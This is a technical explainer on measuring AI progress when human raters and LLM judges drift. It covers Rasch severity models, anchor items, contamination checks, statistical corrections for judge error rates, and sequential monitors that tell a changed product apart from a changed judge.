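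Analysts must choose a zero point, and that choice can decide the result. If they set average severity to zero at each date, they assume that the raters as a group did not drift, so they attribute any rise in scores to progress. If they instead set average quality to zero at each date, they assume no progress and attribute the same rise to leniency. A reader who sees a trend in "severity-adjusted" scores should check which quantity the analysts held fixed.

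**Anchor responses** are the most direct link, since a stored output has the same quality whenever somebody marks it. Suppose a judge changes its verdict on 30 anchors, 20 from pass to fail and 10 from fail to pass. By the formula for disputed outputs, its severity has risen by log(20/10), or about 0.7 logits. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.5, so 30 changed verdicts are too few to establish even a shift of this size. Marks on a longer scale carry more information. In his essay-grading study, Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000 was enough to detect four of the five judge upgrades, while detecting the smallest shift took about 100 essays.

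This link fails if raters recognize the anchors, if a judge's developer has trained it on them, or if the evaluator's standard has shifted by a different amount on other outputs. In the Gemma upgrade, for example, the judge shifted nearly three times as much on the anchors as on the larger pool.

Raters who work at both dates can link the two sets of ratings if their own severity has stayed the same. Arena's returning voters became harsher, so an analyst who assumed their severity was constant would have concluded that the unchanged models were getting worse. A frozen LLM judge avoids this problem but may still misjudge new kinds of answers.

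**Anchor items**, or repeated test questions, can't separate quality from severity by themselves. Even if every item's difficulty is known and fixed, an analyst can still add 0.5 to both quality and severity without changing the fit. Anchor items correct for changes in test difficulty. They are enough only when the marking can't change, as when unchanged code checks multiple-choice answers against a key.

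### Correcting the marks of fifteen raters

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to data that OpenAI released from an early project on training AI with human feedback. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models but also people and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences.

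Agreement between raters was modest, with a weighted kappa between 0.31 and 0.50, although the large share of 7s lowers these figures. The model was more specific, identifying three raters as lenient towards most sources and three as severe. One of the severe raters, R10, also avoided the ends of the scale. Researchers call this centrality, and the model can capture it by giving each rater separate thresholds.

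A few unusual raters matter more in AI annotation than in large examinations. If one of 15 raters with equal workloads marks 2 points too low, the average falls by 0.13 points, but in a team of three it falls by 0.67. If that rater joined between two model releases, the newer model would look worse by that amount.

The correction also changed the ranking. In the raw averages, T5 ranked first among the language models. After correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. R10 had rated many summaries from one of these two models, so that model's raw average may have been too low.

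However, this new ranking is less convincing than the findings about the raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate a single model that included all the sources, so they fitted one for each. Each fit has its own free constant, just as each date does, so the qualities are comparable only if the raters who set the zero point were equally severe each time. Most raters scored every source's summary of any article they took on, so a rater who is merely severe lowers all the sources' scores about equally, and severity alone should not reorder them much. The paper presents its results as a proof of concept, and a joint fit with more overlap between raters would be a better test.

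### Letting severity change

The basic model gives each rater a single severity across all periods. To study drift, analysts can either add a term for time, which captures the average change across all raters, or estimate a separate severity for each rater in each period. The second option is necessary if some raters become stricter while others become more lenient, because the average would hide both changes.

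Raters can also change in ways other than severity. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, distinguished three pairs of effects. Primacy and recency concern differences in severity between early and late marking. In differential centrality, a rater begins to use the middle of the scale more, and in differential extremism, the ends. Practice makes a rater more accurate, and fatigue less.

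They tested Rasch methods on simulated marks, where they knew which raters had changed. The methods worked well for the first two pairs, especially when the effects were moderate or large, and raised about as many false alarms as expected. For practice and fatigue, the methods detected more than half of the affected raters only when the effect was very large. This makes sense because a loss of accuracy only scatters marks, whereas a change in severity pushes many of them in the same direction. Finding no drift with these methods therefore doesn't show that raters are as accurate as before.

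Separate severities for every period also need a lot of data. Ten raters and five periods require 50 estimates, some of which may depend on only a few marks. A Bayesian extension of the model makes them more precise by linking each period to the one before:

severity in this period = severity in the last period + a random step

The typical step size, σ, differs by rater. A steady rater has a small σ, so an unusual day moves the estimate only a little. A rater who drifts has a larger σ, which lets the estimate follow the marks.

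In simulations, this link made the severity estimates more accurate, especially when data were scarce. On a scale where raters' starting severities had a standard deviation of 1, it reduced the typical error by 0.08 when every rater marked every essay and by 0.12 when only two raters marked each one.

A trial with real essays tested whether the extension detects drift that is known to exist. Ten raters marked 134 essays by Japanese university students over four days, and five more marked the same essays with instructions to be biased, each in a different way. One had to become steadily stricter, one steadily more lenient, and one had to change direction from day to day. Another had to favour the middle marks, and the last had to favour the marks 1, 3 and 5. The estimates reproduced all five patterns and also showed that one of the ordinary raters changed severity from day to day.

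The raters marked the same essays in different random orders, so average essay quality did not depend on the day. AI evaluation lacks this advantage because later outputs come from newer models. Without anchors to connect the dates, the extension still produces a neat curve of severity over time, but its assumptions about typical step sizes and typical quality determine how much of the change counts as drift.

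Gradual steps also describe a judge replacement poorly. In the simulations, assuming very small steps flattened real changes in severity. When a team switches to a new LLM judge, it should estimate that judge's severity afresh, as it would for a new rater.

### Linking tests through shared questions

The same mathematics applies to test questions. For a question that code marks right or wrong, the simplest Rasch model is

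log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty

If a new test is easier than the old one, AI models score higher on it without being more able. Analysts can measure the difference in difficulty with anchor items, which are questions that appear on both tests. If a new model answers half of the anchors and 73% of the new questions correctly, the new questions are about 1 logit easier than the anchors, and an analyst can use that difference to put them on the old scale. Indexes that combine many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, need such links between tests.

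One way to add questions is to re-estimate everything whenever the test grows. But each new fit can move the zero point and stretch the scale, so a model's old ability of 1.2 might become 0.9 although nobody ran it again. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, avoid this with fixed-parameter calibration, an established method in educational testing:

1. Reference models answer the first dataset, and the analysts estimate each question's parameters.
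2. The analysts choose about 100 representative questions as anchors and freeze their parameters.
3. When a new dataset arrives, they estimate its parameters without changing those of the existing anchors, then choose anchors from it too.
4. A new AI model answers only the anchors. The analysts estimate its ability from them and predict its score on the full datasets.

Their version is more flexible than the Rasch model. It allows several kinds of ability and gives each question its own discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones.

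With about 400 models and 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were within 2–3 percentage points of the full scores on average. The error did not build up as the researchers added datasets. Choosing only the most discriminating questions as anchors gave much worse predictions than choosing questions that covered the whole range.

The statistical model had only a small advantage over a plain random sample when the samples were large. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six datasets, the predicted and full rankings correlated at 0.94 with 100 anchors per dataset, compared with 0.91 for the same number of random questions. With 25 questions, the figures were 0.88 and 0.82. The method also needed about 100 reference models to work reliably on this leaderboard, and a company that tests only its own products will not have that many. An average error of 2–3 points is also too large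 to confirm a 2-point gain between two versions.

The experiment also simulated the passage of time by adding existing datasets in random order. It therefore shows that the calculations remain stable as a test grows, but not that anchor questions keep the same difficulty over the years.

AI models that take two tests can link them, just as questions shared by both tests can. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) calibrated separate sets of questions and then aligned them through the AI models that had answered every set. Educational researchers call this common-person linking. It suits AI particularly well because a frozen model does not learn from the first test before taking the second, as a pupil might. A team could link each new test to earlier ones by running several old models on it, as long as the vendors keep those models available.

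Anchors also become less useful as AI models improve and the anchors become too easy for them. Under the Rasch model, an answer is most informative when the chance of success is 50%. At 95%, it provides about a fifth as much information, and at 99% about a twenty-fifth. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, calibrated their questions with nine reference models and kept those that at least one of the nine passed between 20% and 80% of the time. If a new model is too strong or too weak for these questions, an automatic search generates new ones that the model passes about half the time. The same nine reference models then answer the new questions, which places them on the existing scale. Very hard questions may be difficult to place this way, because their difficulty can't be estimated from reference models that always fail them.

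### When an anchor question leaks

Psychometricians call it item parameter drift when an unchanged question becomes easier or harder relative to the others. In AI testing, an obvious cause is that a question and its answer leak into a model's training data. A question may also become relatively easy because developers have trained their models heavily on the skill it tests. That may count as real progress on a test of that skill, but it makes the question a poor anchor for a test of general ability.

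A few leaked anchors can distort the whole link. Suppose that four of 20 anchors leak and each becomes 1.5 logits easier for new models. An analyst who treats all the anchors as unchanged will overestimate the new models' abilities by about 4 × 1.5 / 20 = 0.3 logits, enough to raise an expected score from 50% to 57%.

The error can then spread to questions that haven't leaked. If these new models help calibrate the next set of questions, the questions look 0.3 logits harder than they are, because models with overestimated abilities get them wrong more often than expected. The ability estimate of any later model that answers these questions will then be 0.3 logits too high, even if that model never saw the leaked anchors.

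The usual remedy is to find anchors whose difficulty has moved relative to the rest, remove them, re-estimate the abilities, and repeat. This works if most anchors are sound. If 15 of 20 anchors have leaked, the five sound ones will look unusually hard, and the procedure may remove those instead.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) tests for leaked questions by comparing how models do on each question and on a paraphrase of it. A model that has the skill should do equally well on both, while one that has memorized the question should do better on the original wording. Xiao and Cheng checked this with copies of a small Llama 2 model that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. After correcting for how the model did on both versions without this training, they found an average advantage of 18.7 percentage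 points on the original wording, compared with −1.2 for copies trained only on legitimate practice material.

The correction is essential because paraphrasing can change a question's difficulty. On the benchmark HellaSwag, uncontaminated models scored about 21 points higher on the original wording than on the paraphrase, so without the correction they would have looked contaminated. The test also misses leaked paraphrases, although a comparison with newly written questions of the same kind did reveal them.

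The rankings of 47 public models on the original and paraphrased questions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. The clearest sign of contamination was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Qwen1.5-110B-Chat had a 16.4-point advantage on the original wording compared with the typical model.

This is reassuring for anyone who compares models at a single date, but less so for anyone measuring progress over time. A leak that helps all current models equally doesn't change their ranking, but it raises their scores relative to those of earlier models. Xiao and Cheng acknowledge that their method can't detect a leak shared by every model. They also tried to compare models trained before and after a benchmark's release, but in one collection, nine of the 11 benchmarks had no model old enough for a clean comparison. Questions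 that developers keep secret are therefore better anchors, provided they stay secret when somebody sends them to a vendor's model.

### LLM raters on a human scale

When LLMs are the raters, human ratings can provide the fixed scale. For *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used an existing collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hate speech. For each comment, raters answered ten questions, ranging from its general tone to whether it called for violence or genocide. The researchers fixed the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty at the values estimated from these human ratings. They then had LLMs rate 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings, and used the fixed values to estimate the LLMs' severity.

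Here, a severe rater needs more evidence before calling a comment hateful. If an AI system had written the comments, a severe rater would make it look safer. All nine main LLMs were less severe than the median human, so they flagged comments as hateful more readily.

Across a larger group of 33 LLMs, severity had a correlation of 0.52 with general capability, as measured by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. A company that switches to a more capable safety judge might therefore see fewer flags on the same outputs and wrongly conclude that its product had become safer. But capability accounts for only about 27% of the variation in severity, and LLMs from the same company often differed widely. The correlation is too weak to predict how a particular upgrade would change severity, so the company would have to measure the change on anchor responses.

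Sachdeva and Boudol suggest possible reasons for the correlation, including changes in training over time, the spread of reasoning models and a better grasp of nuance. The comments in their study were written by people, so the figures may not carry over to AI output.

Correlation with human marks doesn't measure a judge's severity, because adding the same amount to every mark the judge gives leaves the correlation unchanged. On one set of essays, Sunkavalli's 12 judges all had correlations with human marks between 0.47 and 0.56. Yet the most lenient judge scored the essays 219 points higher on average than the most severe, on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

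A judge's severity also depends on its instructions. When Sunkavalli reworded the marking guide, the order of the judges from most lenient to most severe changed little for Portuguese essays (τ = 0.89) but much more for English essays (τ = 0.56). A severity estimate therefore applies to a judge together with its prompt.

### When one severity number is too simple

A single severity score describes an evaluator well only if the evaluator is about equally severe on everything it rates. Sachdeva and Boudol tested this by adding a term for each combination of LLM and question. Of the 90 terms, 30 were statistically significant, far more than the nine expected by chance even at the loosest threshold they reported. All nine LLMs were more likely to call a comment hate speech than their overall severity implied, but they were generally less likely to say that it dehumanized people or called for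 violence or genocide.

The LLMs' severity also varied with the group a comment attacked, and the effect was significant for 82 of 126 combinations of LLM and target group. All the LLMs had a lower bar for calling comments about Muslims hateful than their overall severity implied, and they generally had a higher bar for comments about gay people.

Differences like these can look like drift when the test material changes. Suppose a judge is 0.5 logits more severe on topic A than on topic B, and topic A grows from 20% to 60% of the test. The judge's average severity rises by 0.2 logits, even though its severity on each topic and the quality of the outputs have stayed the same. A team can avoid this by keeping the mix of topics constant or by estimating severity separately for each topic.

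Even the order of the questions in the prompt can change severity. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order, the four least capable of the nine LLMs became significantly more severe. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by nearly half.

The estimated thresholds can also be out of order. This happened on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, where the step to a stronger answer could have a lower threshold than the step before it, so the extra answer options did not work as separate levels of hatefulness. The LLMs still agreed well with each other on the question about violence (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758). Merging neighbouring options can repair such a scale, but the team must then merge them in the old data too.

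One way to find these problems is to examine the residuals, the differences between a judge's marks and the fitted model's predictions. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses them to check the fit of separate Rasch models for human and LLM raters of summaries. If one judge's residuals are mostly positive for a new AI model, the judge favours that model more than the other judges do. Residuals don't reveal a bias that all the judges share equally, because the fitted model counts it as part of the AI model's quality.

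A severity estimate also cannot correct for a judge that now ranks the outputs in a different order, as some upgraded judges did. Analysts can add terms for topics, criteria and AI models, but each term needs enough data. Seventy comments were enough to estimate one severity per LLM, but they did not cover all the target groups, so Sachdeva and Boudol used 5,990 comments for the analysis by target group. A team with a few dozen anchor responses can estimate a judge's overall severity, but it can rarely tell whether the judge has become stricter on one topic and more lenient on another.

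## How can human labels correct a judge's scores at each date?

A team that can get human labels for some outputs at each date can change judges between dates. It can use the labels to measure the judge's errors at each date, correct that date's score, and compare the corrected scores. The comparison then depends on who labels the outputs and how many they label.

### Correcting for known error rates

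A judge that passes or fails outputs can make two kinds of mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. The pass rate it reports includes the good outputs it passes correctly and the bad ones it passes by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

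true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the screening test is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 outputs are good at both dates, and that the team replaces its judge in between:

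| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Good outputs passed | 54 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Bad outputs passed | 8 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Observed pass rate | 62% | 69% |
| Corrected pass rate | 0.42 / 0.70 = 60% | 0.39 / 0.65 = 60% |

The apparent gain of 7 points came entirely from the change of judge. If the team had kept the old judge's error rates, it would have "corrected" the new score to (0.69 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 70%. That is a false gain of 10 points, which is worse than the 7 points without correction. The new judge therefore needs its own error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) notes that a team can run the new judge on outputs that people have already labelled, so this doesn't require new human labels.

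The formula's denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Even when a judge's error rates stay constant, the measured gain is J times the real gain, so a real rise from 60% to 70% would appear as a rise from 62% to 69% in the old judge's scores. Freezing a judge can therefore hide progress.

### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference corrects a score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine-made predictions and few real measurements. With an LLM judge, it works like this:

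1. The judge scores all the outputs.
2. People label a random sample of them.
3. For each output in the sample, the team subtracts the judge's score from the human label, then averages these differences.
4. It adds the average difference to the judge's overall score.

For example, the new judge passes 69% of 10,000 outputs. In a random sample of 200 of those outputs, the judge passes 140 and people pass 122, so the judge's pass rate is 9 points higher than theirs. Subtracting 9 points from 69% gives a corrected score of 60%.

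The method also works for marks on a longer scale. The Rogan–Gladen approach would require estimates of how often the judge gives each possible mark for each true mark, or 30 separate rates on a six-point scale. Both methods require labels that the team did not use to tune the judge's prompt.

If the judge is poor, its errors can make the result less precise than the human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this with a weight, λ:

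corrected score = average human label in the sample + λ × (judge's average over all outputs − judge's average over the sample)

If the judge gives the sample higher marks than the outputs as a whole, the sample is probably better than average, and the formula lowers the estimate. Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, while λ = 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The tuned version sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero.

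### Why the labels must come from current outputs

The average difference depends on the share of outputs that are good. On the old model's outputs, 60% of which are good, the old judge's score is 2 points too high. If 80% of a new model's outputs are good, the same judge reports 76%, which is 4 points too low. A team that reused the old correction would subtract 2 points and get 74%, so it would report a gain of 14 points instead of the real 20.

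The Rogan–Gladen formula would give the correct 80% here, even with error rates estimated from the old outputs. Lee and colleagues consider this its main advantage. In their simulations, it remained unbiased when the share of good outputs differed between the labelled examples and the test, while prediction-powered inference did not. But the correction works only if the judge is as accurate on the new outputs as on the old ones. This condition can fail when the new problems are harder, since Omni-Judge rejected more correct answers on hard problems.

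Fiedler tested what happens when a team reuses error rates from an older model. The set-up treated Qwen 2.5 7B as the established model, with labels already available, and Gemma 3 12B as the challenger. The judges read each model's reasoning on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, without the final answer, and decided whether it led to the right choice. The answer key supplied the true labels. These are the results for biology, with Mistral Large as the judge:

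| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

The judge passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. When the same error rates are used to correct both models' scores, the corrected difference between them is the raw difference divided by J. The correction can therefore enlarge a difference that favors the wrong model but cannot reverse it.

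None of the methods did well with this judge, whose J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers. Tuned prediction-powered inference at least identified the right leader, but its interval missed the true value. Its estimate was too high by a similar amount with a second judge and the same labelled questions, so an unlucky sample may partly explain the error.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and checking whether the values differ. This check can reveal a problem, but it can't show that sharing error rates between models is safe. On the mathematics questions, the two values of J did not differ significantly, yet shared error rates turned a true lead of 0.3 points for Gemma into a deficit of 8.9. The check also requires labels for the new model, and a team that has those has little reason to rely on the old ones.

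### How many labels a correction needs

A correction replaces bias with uncertainty. If the judge has scored so many outputs that their random variation hardly matters, the variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate is approximately

[(1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀) / m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁) / m₁] / J²

where θ is the true pass rate, q₀ is specificity, q₁ is sensitivity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good outputs that people have labelled. Because of the division by J², a weak judge needs far more labels than a good one.

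For the two judges in the worked example, 200 random labels give these 95% margins of error:

| Method | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±6.8 | ±7.2 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±5.2 | ±5.2 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±4.8 | ±4.9 |

With 50 labels, all these margins double. The Rogan–Gladen correction does no better here than ignoring the judge and averaging the 200 labels, because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and discards their direct evidence about the pass rate. The tuned method uses both, so adding the old judge's scores narrows the margin about as much as 200 extra human labels would.

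Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction is more precise than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half the outputs are good. At 90%, the correction is more precise for true pass rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, where the judge's task may be easier.

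The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini to estimate six models' win rates on Arena, treating 10% of the votes as labelled, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time, but they were wide, averaging 18 to 27 points.

They also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points, but this is a special case. The judge in the example has a specificity of 0.70 and passes 30% of outputs, exactly what it would pass if every output were bad. The corrected rate is therefore 0%, and the interval is cut off at zero. If the same judge passed 50% of outputs, 200 labels split evenly between good and bad outputs would give an interval about 21 points wide.

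When people label a random sample of the current outputs, prediction-powered inference is a better choice than the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in large samples, even the basic version of prediction-powered inference is more precise unless the judge is perfect. For pass-or-fail labels, the paper also shows that no comparable method improves on the tuned version.

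They then estimated Claude Opus 4's win rate against three rivals from Arena votes, using 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals averaged 27–30 points wide for the tuned version and 76–96 points for Rogan–Gladen. The same 41 to 49 votes without any judge would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide by the usual formula. The judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, had J values of only 0.14 to 0.46, so their verdicts probably contained very little information for either method to use.

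A comparison between two dates is less certain than either score, because both have errors. To measure a gain to within 2 points with judges like those in the worked example, a team would need about 2,400 labels at each date using the tuned method, or 4,600 without a judge. Labelling both models' answers to the same questions can reduce these numbers, because differences in question difficulty then partly cancel out. Still, a few hundred labels can't confirm the small improvements typical of successive models, though they can expose a large false gain.

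Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, get somewhat more accurate estimates from scarce labels. They estimate the true rate and the judge's error rates together, and restrict the error rates to a range that is plausible given the labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. However, the method may introduce a small bias, which is a drawback for measuring change because the bias may differ between the two dates.

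### Testing against a safety limit

Safety teams often want to know whether a model's failure rate is below a fixed limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that allows for the judge's errors. The test calculates how many outputs the judge would flag if the model were exactly at the limit, then sets the passing threshold below that number to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. The fewer human labels there are, the lower the threshold, which keeps the risk of approving an unsafe model at about 5%.

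Suppose the limit is a 5% failure rate, and the judge flags 90% of harmful outputs and 10% of harmless ones. If the model's failure rate were exactly 5%, the judge would flag 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 10% = 14% of outputs. With 10,000 judged outputs and 200 labelled ones, ten of which are harmful, the threshold for passing falls to about 10.5%. But this judge would flag 10% of outputs even if the model never failed, so a model would need a true failure rate of about 0.6% to have an even chance of passing. If the team used only the 200 human labels, a model with a failure rate of about 2.5% would have the same chance.

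When failures are rare, a judge has to be very accurate to help, because its false alarms can outnumber the real failures. It can help more when the limit on the failure rate is looser. Feng and colleagues simulated a limit of 25% with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts, and also tested their method on toxic comments, hate speech and a chatbot's answers. The method kept the risk of wrongly approving a model close to 5%. With a good judge, it approved more of the acceptable models than human labels alone did, but with a poor judge it did not. Prediction-powered inference usually did better than their method.

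A version of the test that used the judge's true error rates outperformed all the practical methods. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap". More labels narrow the gap slowly, because halving the error in the estimated rates takes four times as many labels.

### When the human labels drift too

All these corrections assume the human labels are correct. If the raters have become stricter, as Arena's voters did, the corrected scores will reflect their stricter standard. Running the current judge on old outputs with their original labels, as Li does, can show that the judge has changed, but not whether people would now label those outputs differently.

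To find out whether its raters' standard has changed, the team has to rescore old outputs with its current raters, as exam programmes do. Suppose the corrected score rises from 60% in March to 63% in September. In September, the raters relabel 200 randomly chosen March outputs. They change 15 verdicts from pass to fail and 5 from fail to pass, so the pass rate on those outputs falls by 5 points. By September's standard, the March score was about 55%, and the gain is about 8 points instead of 3. The 5-point shift has a margin of error of about 4.3 points, and the gain is even less certain because it also depends on both corrected scores.

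If the team has kept all its March outputs, it can measure the gain more directly. The current judge scores the outputs from both dates, the current raters label a random sample from each date in one mixed batch, and the team uses each date's labels to correct that date's score. This comparison doesn't use an old judge or an old human standard. The raters may still favour the new model's style, and relabelling can't reveal that bias.

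The original March labels are still useful for interpreting older scores, because comparing them with the current labels shows which 20 outputs the verdict changed on. With only 20 to review, experts can examine each one closely to see whether the current raters apply a stricter standard or notice errors that the March raters missed.

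## Can a live pipeline tell whether the system or the judge changed?

When an LLM judge's scores for a deployed product fall, the engineers monitoring it have to decide quickly what to do. They may withdraw a good version because they don't realize the judge has become stricter, or keep giving users worse answers because they wrongly blame the judge.

To tell whether the system or the judge changed, Li adapts the trend scoring used in exam programmes by having the judge regularly rescore stored answers alongside live ones. But a live monitor checks its data after almost every answer, and such repeated checking makes ordinary significance tests unreliable.

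### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm if run once, and each further look at the data adds to that risk. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson calculated that ten looks at the accumulating data of a medical trial raise the risk to nearly 20%. Ten tests on separate data would raise it to 40%. A stricter level of 1.07% per look brings the overall risk back to 5%, but only if researchers decide in advance to look ten times, and a live monitor has no planned last look.

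Li measured the effect with a rolling z-test, which runs after every new score and compares the judge's recent scores on stored answers with their earlier level. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams in which nothing changed, and in 67% on a second dataset. Li calls the test the industry's default method but cites no evidence of how common it is.

### Betting against "nothing has changed"

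An e-process is a test that stays valid however often you check it. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the money of a gambler playing a game that is fair as long as nothing has changed.

Suppose a judge has always passed 80% of a set of stored answers, and a team wants to know if the judge becomes stricter. The team starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets on each answer that the judge rescores. If the judge fails the answer, the money doubles. If the judge passes it, the money shrinks to 75% of its value. At a pass rate of 80%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1, so the game is fair. If the pass rate drops to 60%, the money typically grows by about 11% per answer and reaches 20 units after about 29 answers.

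In a fair game, the chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20 is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, a gambler who always stopped at 20 would make a profit on average, which a fair game rules out. So the team can check after every answer, raise the alarm at 20 units, and keep the risk of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%. It can change the size of its bets as long as it sets each bet before seeing the result.

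### Two monitors and a waiting period

Li's system runs two sets of e-processes:

1. **The main monitor follows the product.** A cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scores every live answer, and a stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores a random 30%. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. Each e-process tests whether the average for one topic and one criterion, such as the helpfulness of creative writing, has fallen more than 0.05 below its starting level on a scale from 0 to 1.
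2. **The team stores anchor responses.** Before monitoring starts, it sets aside 200 answers that people have already scored. After every fifth live answer, the current strong judge rescores one anchor, chosen at random.
3. **The second monitor follows the judge.** For each criterion, it tests whether the average gap between the judge's scores and the human labels has moved up or down since the start.
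4. **A rule turns the alarms into a verdict.** It depends on which alarm comes first and on a waiting period called the guard window.

| Alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither monitor | No change |
| Anchor monitor, either before the main monitor or within the guard window after it | Judge |
| Main monitor, with no anchor alarm before the guard window ends | System |

The waiting period is needed because a stricter judge also lowers the live scores, so the main monitor may raise its alarm first. A window of 300 answers delays a "system" verdict by about 43 minutes for a product that gives 10,000 answers a day.

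Each monitor runs many tests at once, so it needs a higher threshold to limit false alarms. With six topics and five criteria, the main monitor has 30 e-processes, and it raises an alarm only when one of them reaches 300 units, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 10%. Pooling the topics would lower the threshold, but in Li's experiments a pooled monitor never detected a mild decline confined to one topic.

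The current product did not write the anchors, so changes to it can't affect them. Their text and human labels stay fixed, so only the judge can change the average gap. The team therefore won't mistake a worse product for a changed judge, apart from the 10% risk of a false alarm it has accepted.

The human labels matter less here than Li's description suggests. They never change, so they cancel out when the team compares today's average gap with the original one. The team could use the judge's earlier scores as the reference instead. The labels are useful afterwards for checking whether the new judge agrees with people more or less than the old one did.

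### How often the verdict was right

Li tested the method on 1,498 answers from HelpSteer2, a collection of rated assistant responses, and 1,498 summaries of online posts from TL;DR. Li ran 60 simulated streams per condition. Each stream contained 1,200 items, and any change started at item 300.

Li tested two real judge changes. The first replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on every criterion except correctness in HelpSteer2. Li calls this a silent version change, although it also moves from Google's Pro line to a smaller model. The second kept the same model but used a prompt telling it to choose the lower score when in doubt, which lowered average scores on the summaries by 0.10 to 0.23. To simulate a worse product, Li replaced good answers in one topic with bad ones that the cheap judge overrated.

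| Condition | Correct verdict | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Worse product | System | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| New judge version | Judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt | Judge | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt and worse product | Judge | 53 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The two rows for the stricter prompt use a guard window of 300 items. Together they give Li's headline result of 110 correct attributions out of 120 on HelpSteer2. With a window of 50 items, 91 were correct.

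When both the product and the judge have changed, Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict because a changed judge makes the main alarm untrustworthy. But an engineer who stops at that verdict would miss a real decline in all 53 of those HelpSteer2 streams. The 57 of 60 result is therefore the clearest measure of how well the method separates the two causes. After a "judge" verdict, the team still has to rescore earlier product answers with the new judge to tell whether the product changed.

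The version change was an easier test of attribution. It made the judge more lenient, and the main monitor checks only for falling scores, so a "system" verdict was very unlikely. The result shows that the anchors can reveal a small change, typically about 500 items after it happens. The 60 of 60 figure may be slightly high. When Li compared detectors on the same anchor scores, the rate was 97%, probably because that comparison excludes two alarms that came before the change.

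The method was worse at detecting a decline in the product than at attributing a change to the judge. On HelpSteer2, 17 of the 60 declines raised no alarm. Across topics and criteria, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, and was close to zero for complexity and verbosity, where the cheap judge was unreliable. A verdict of "no change" is therefore weak evidence that the product is still as good as before.

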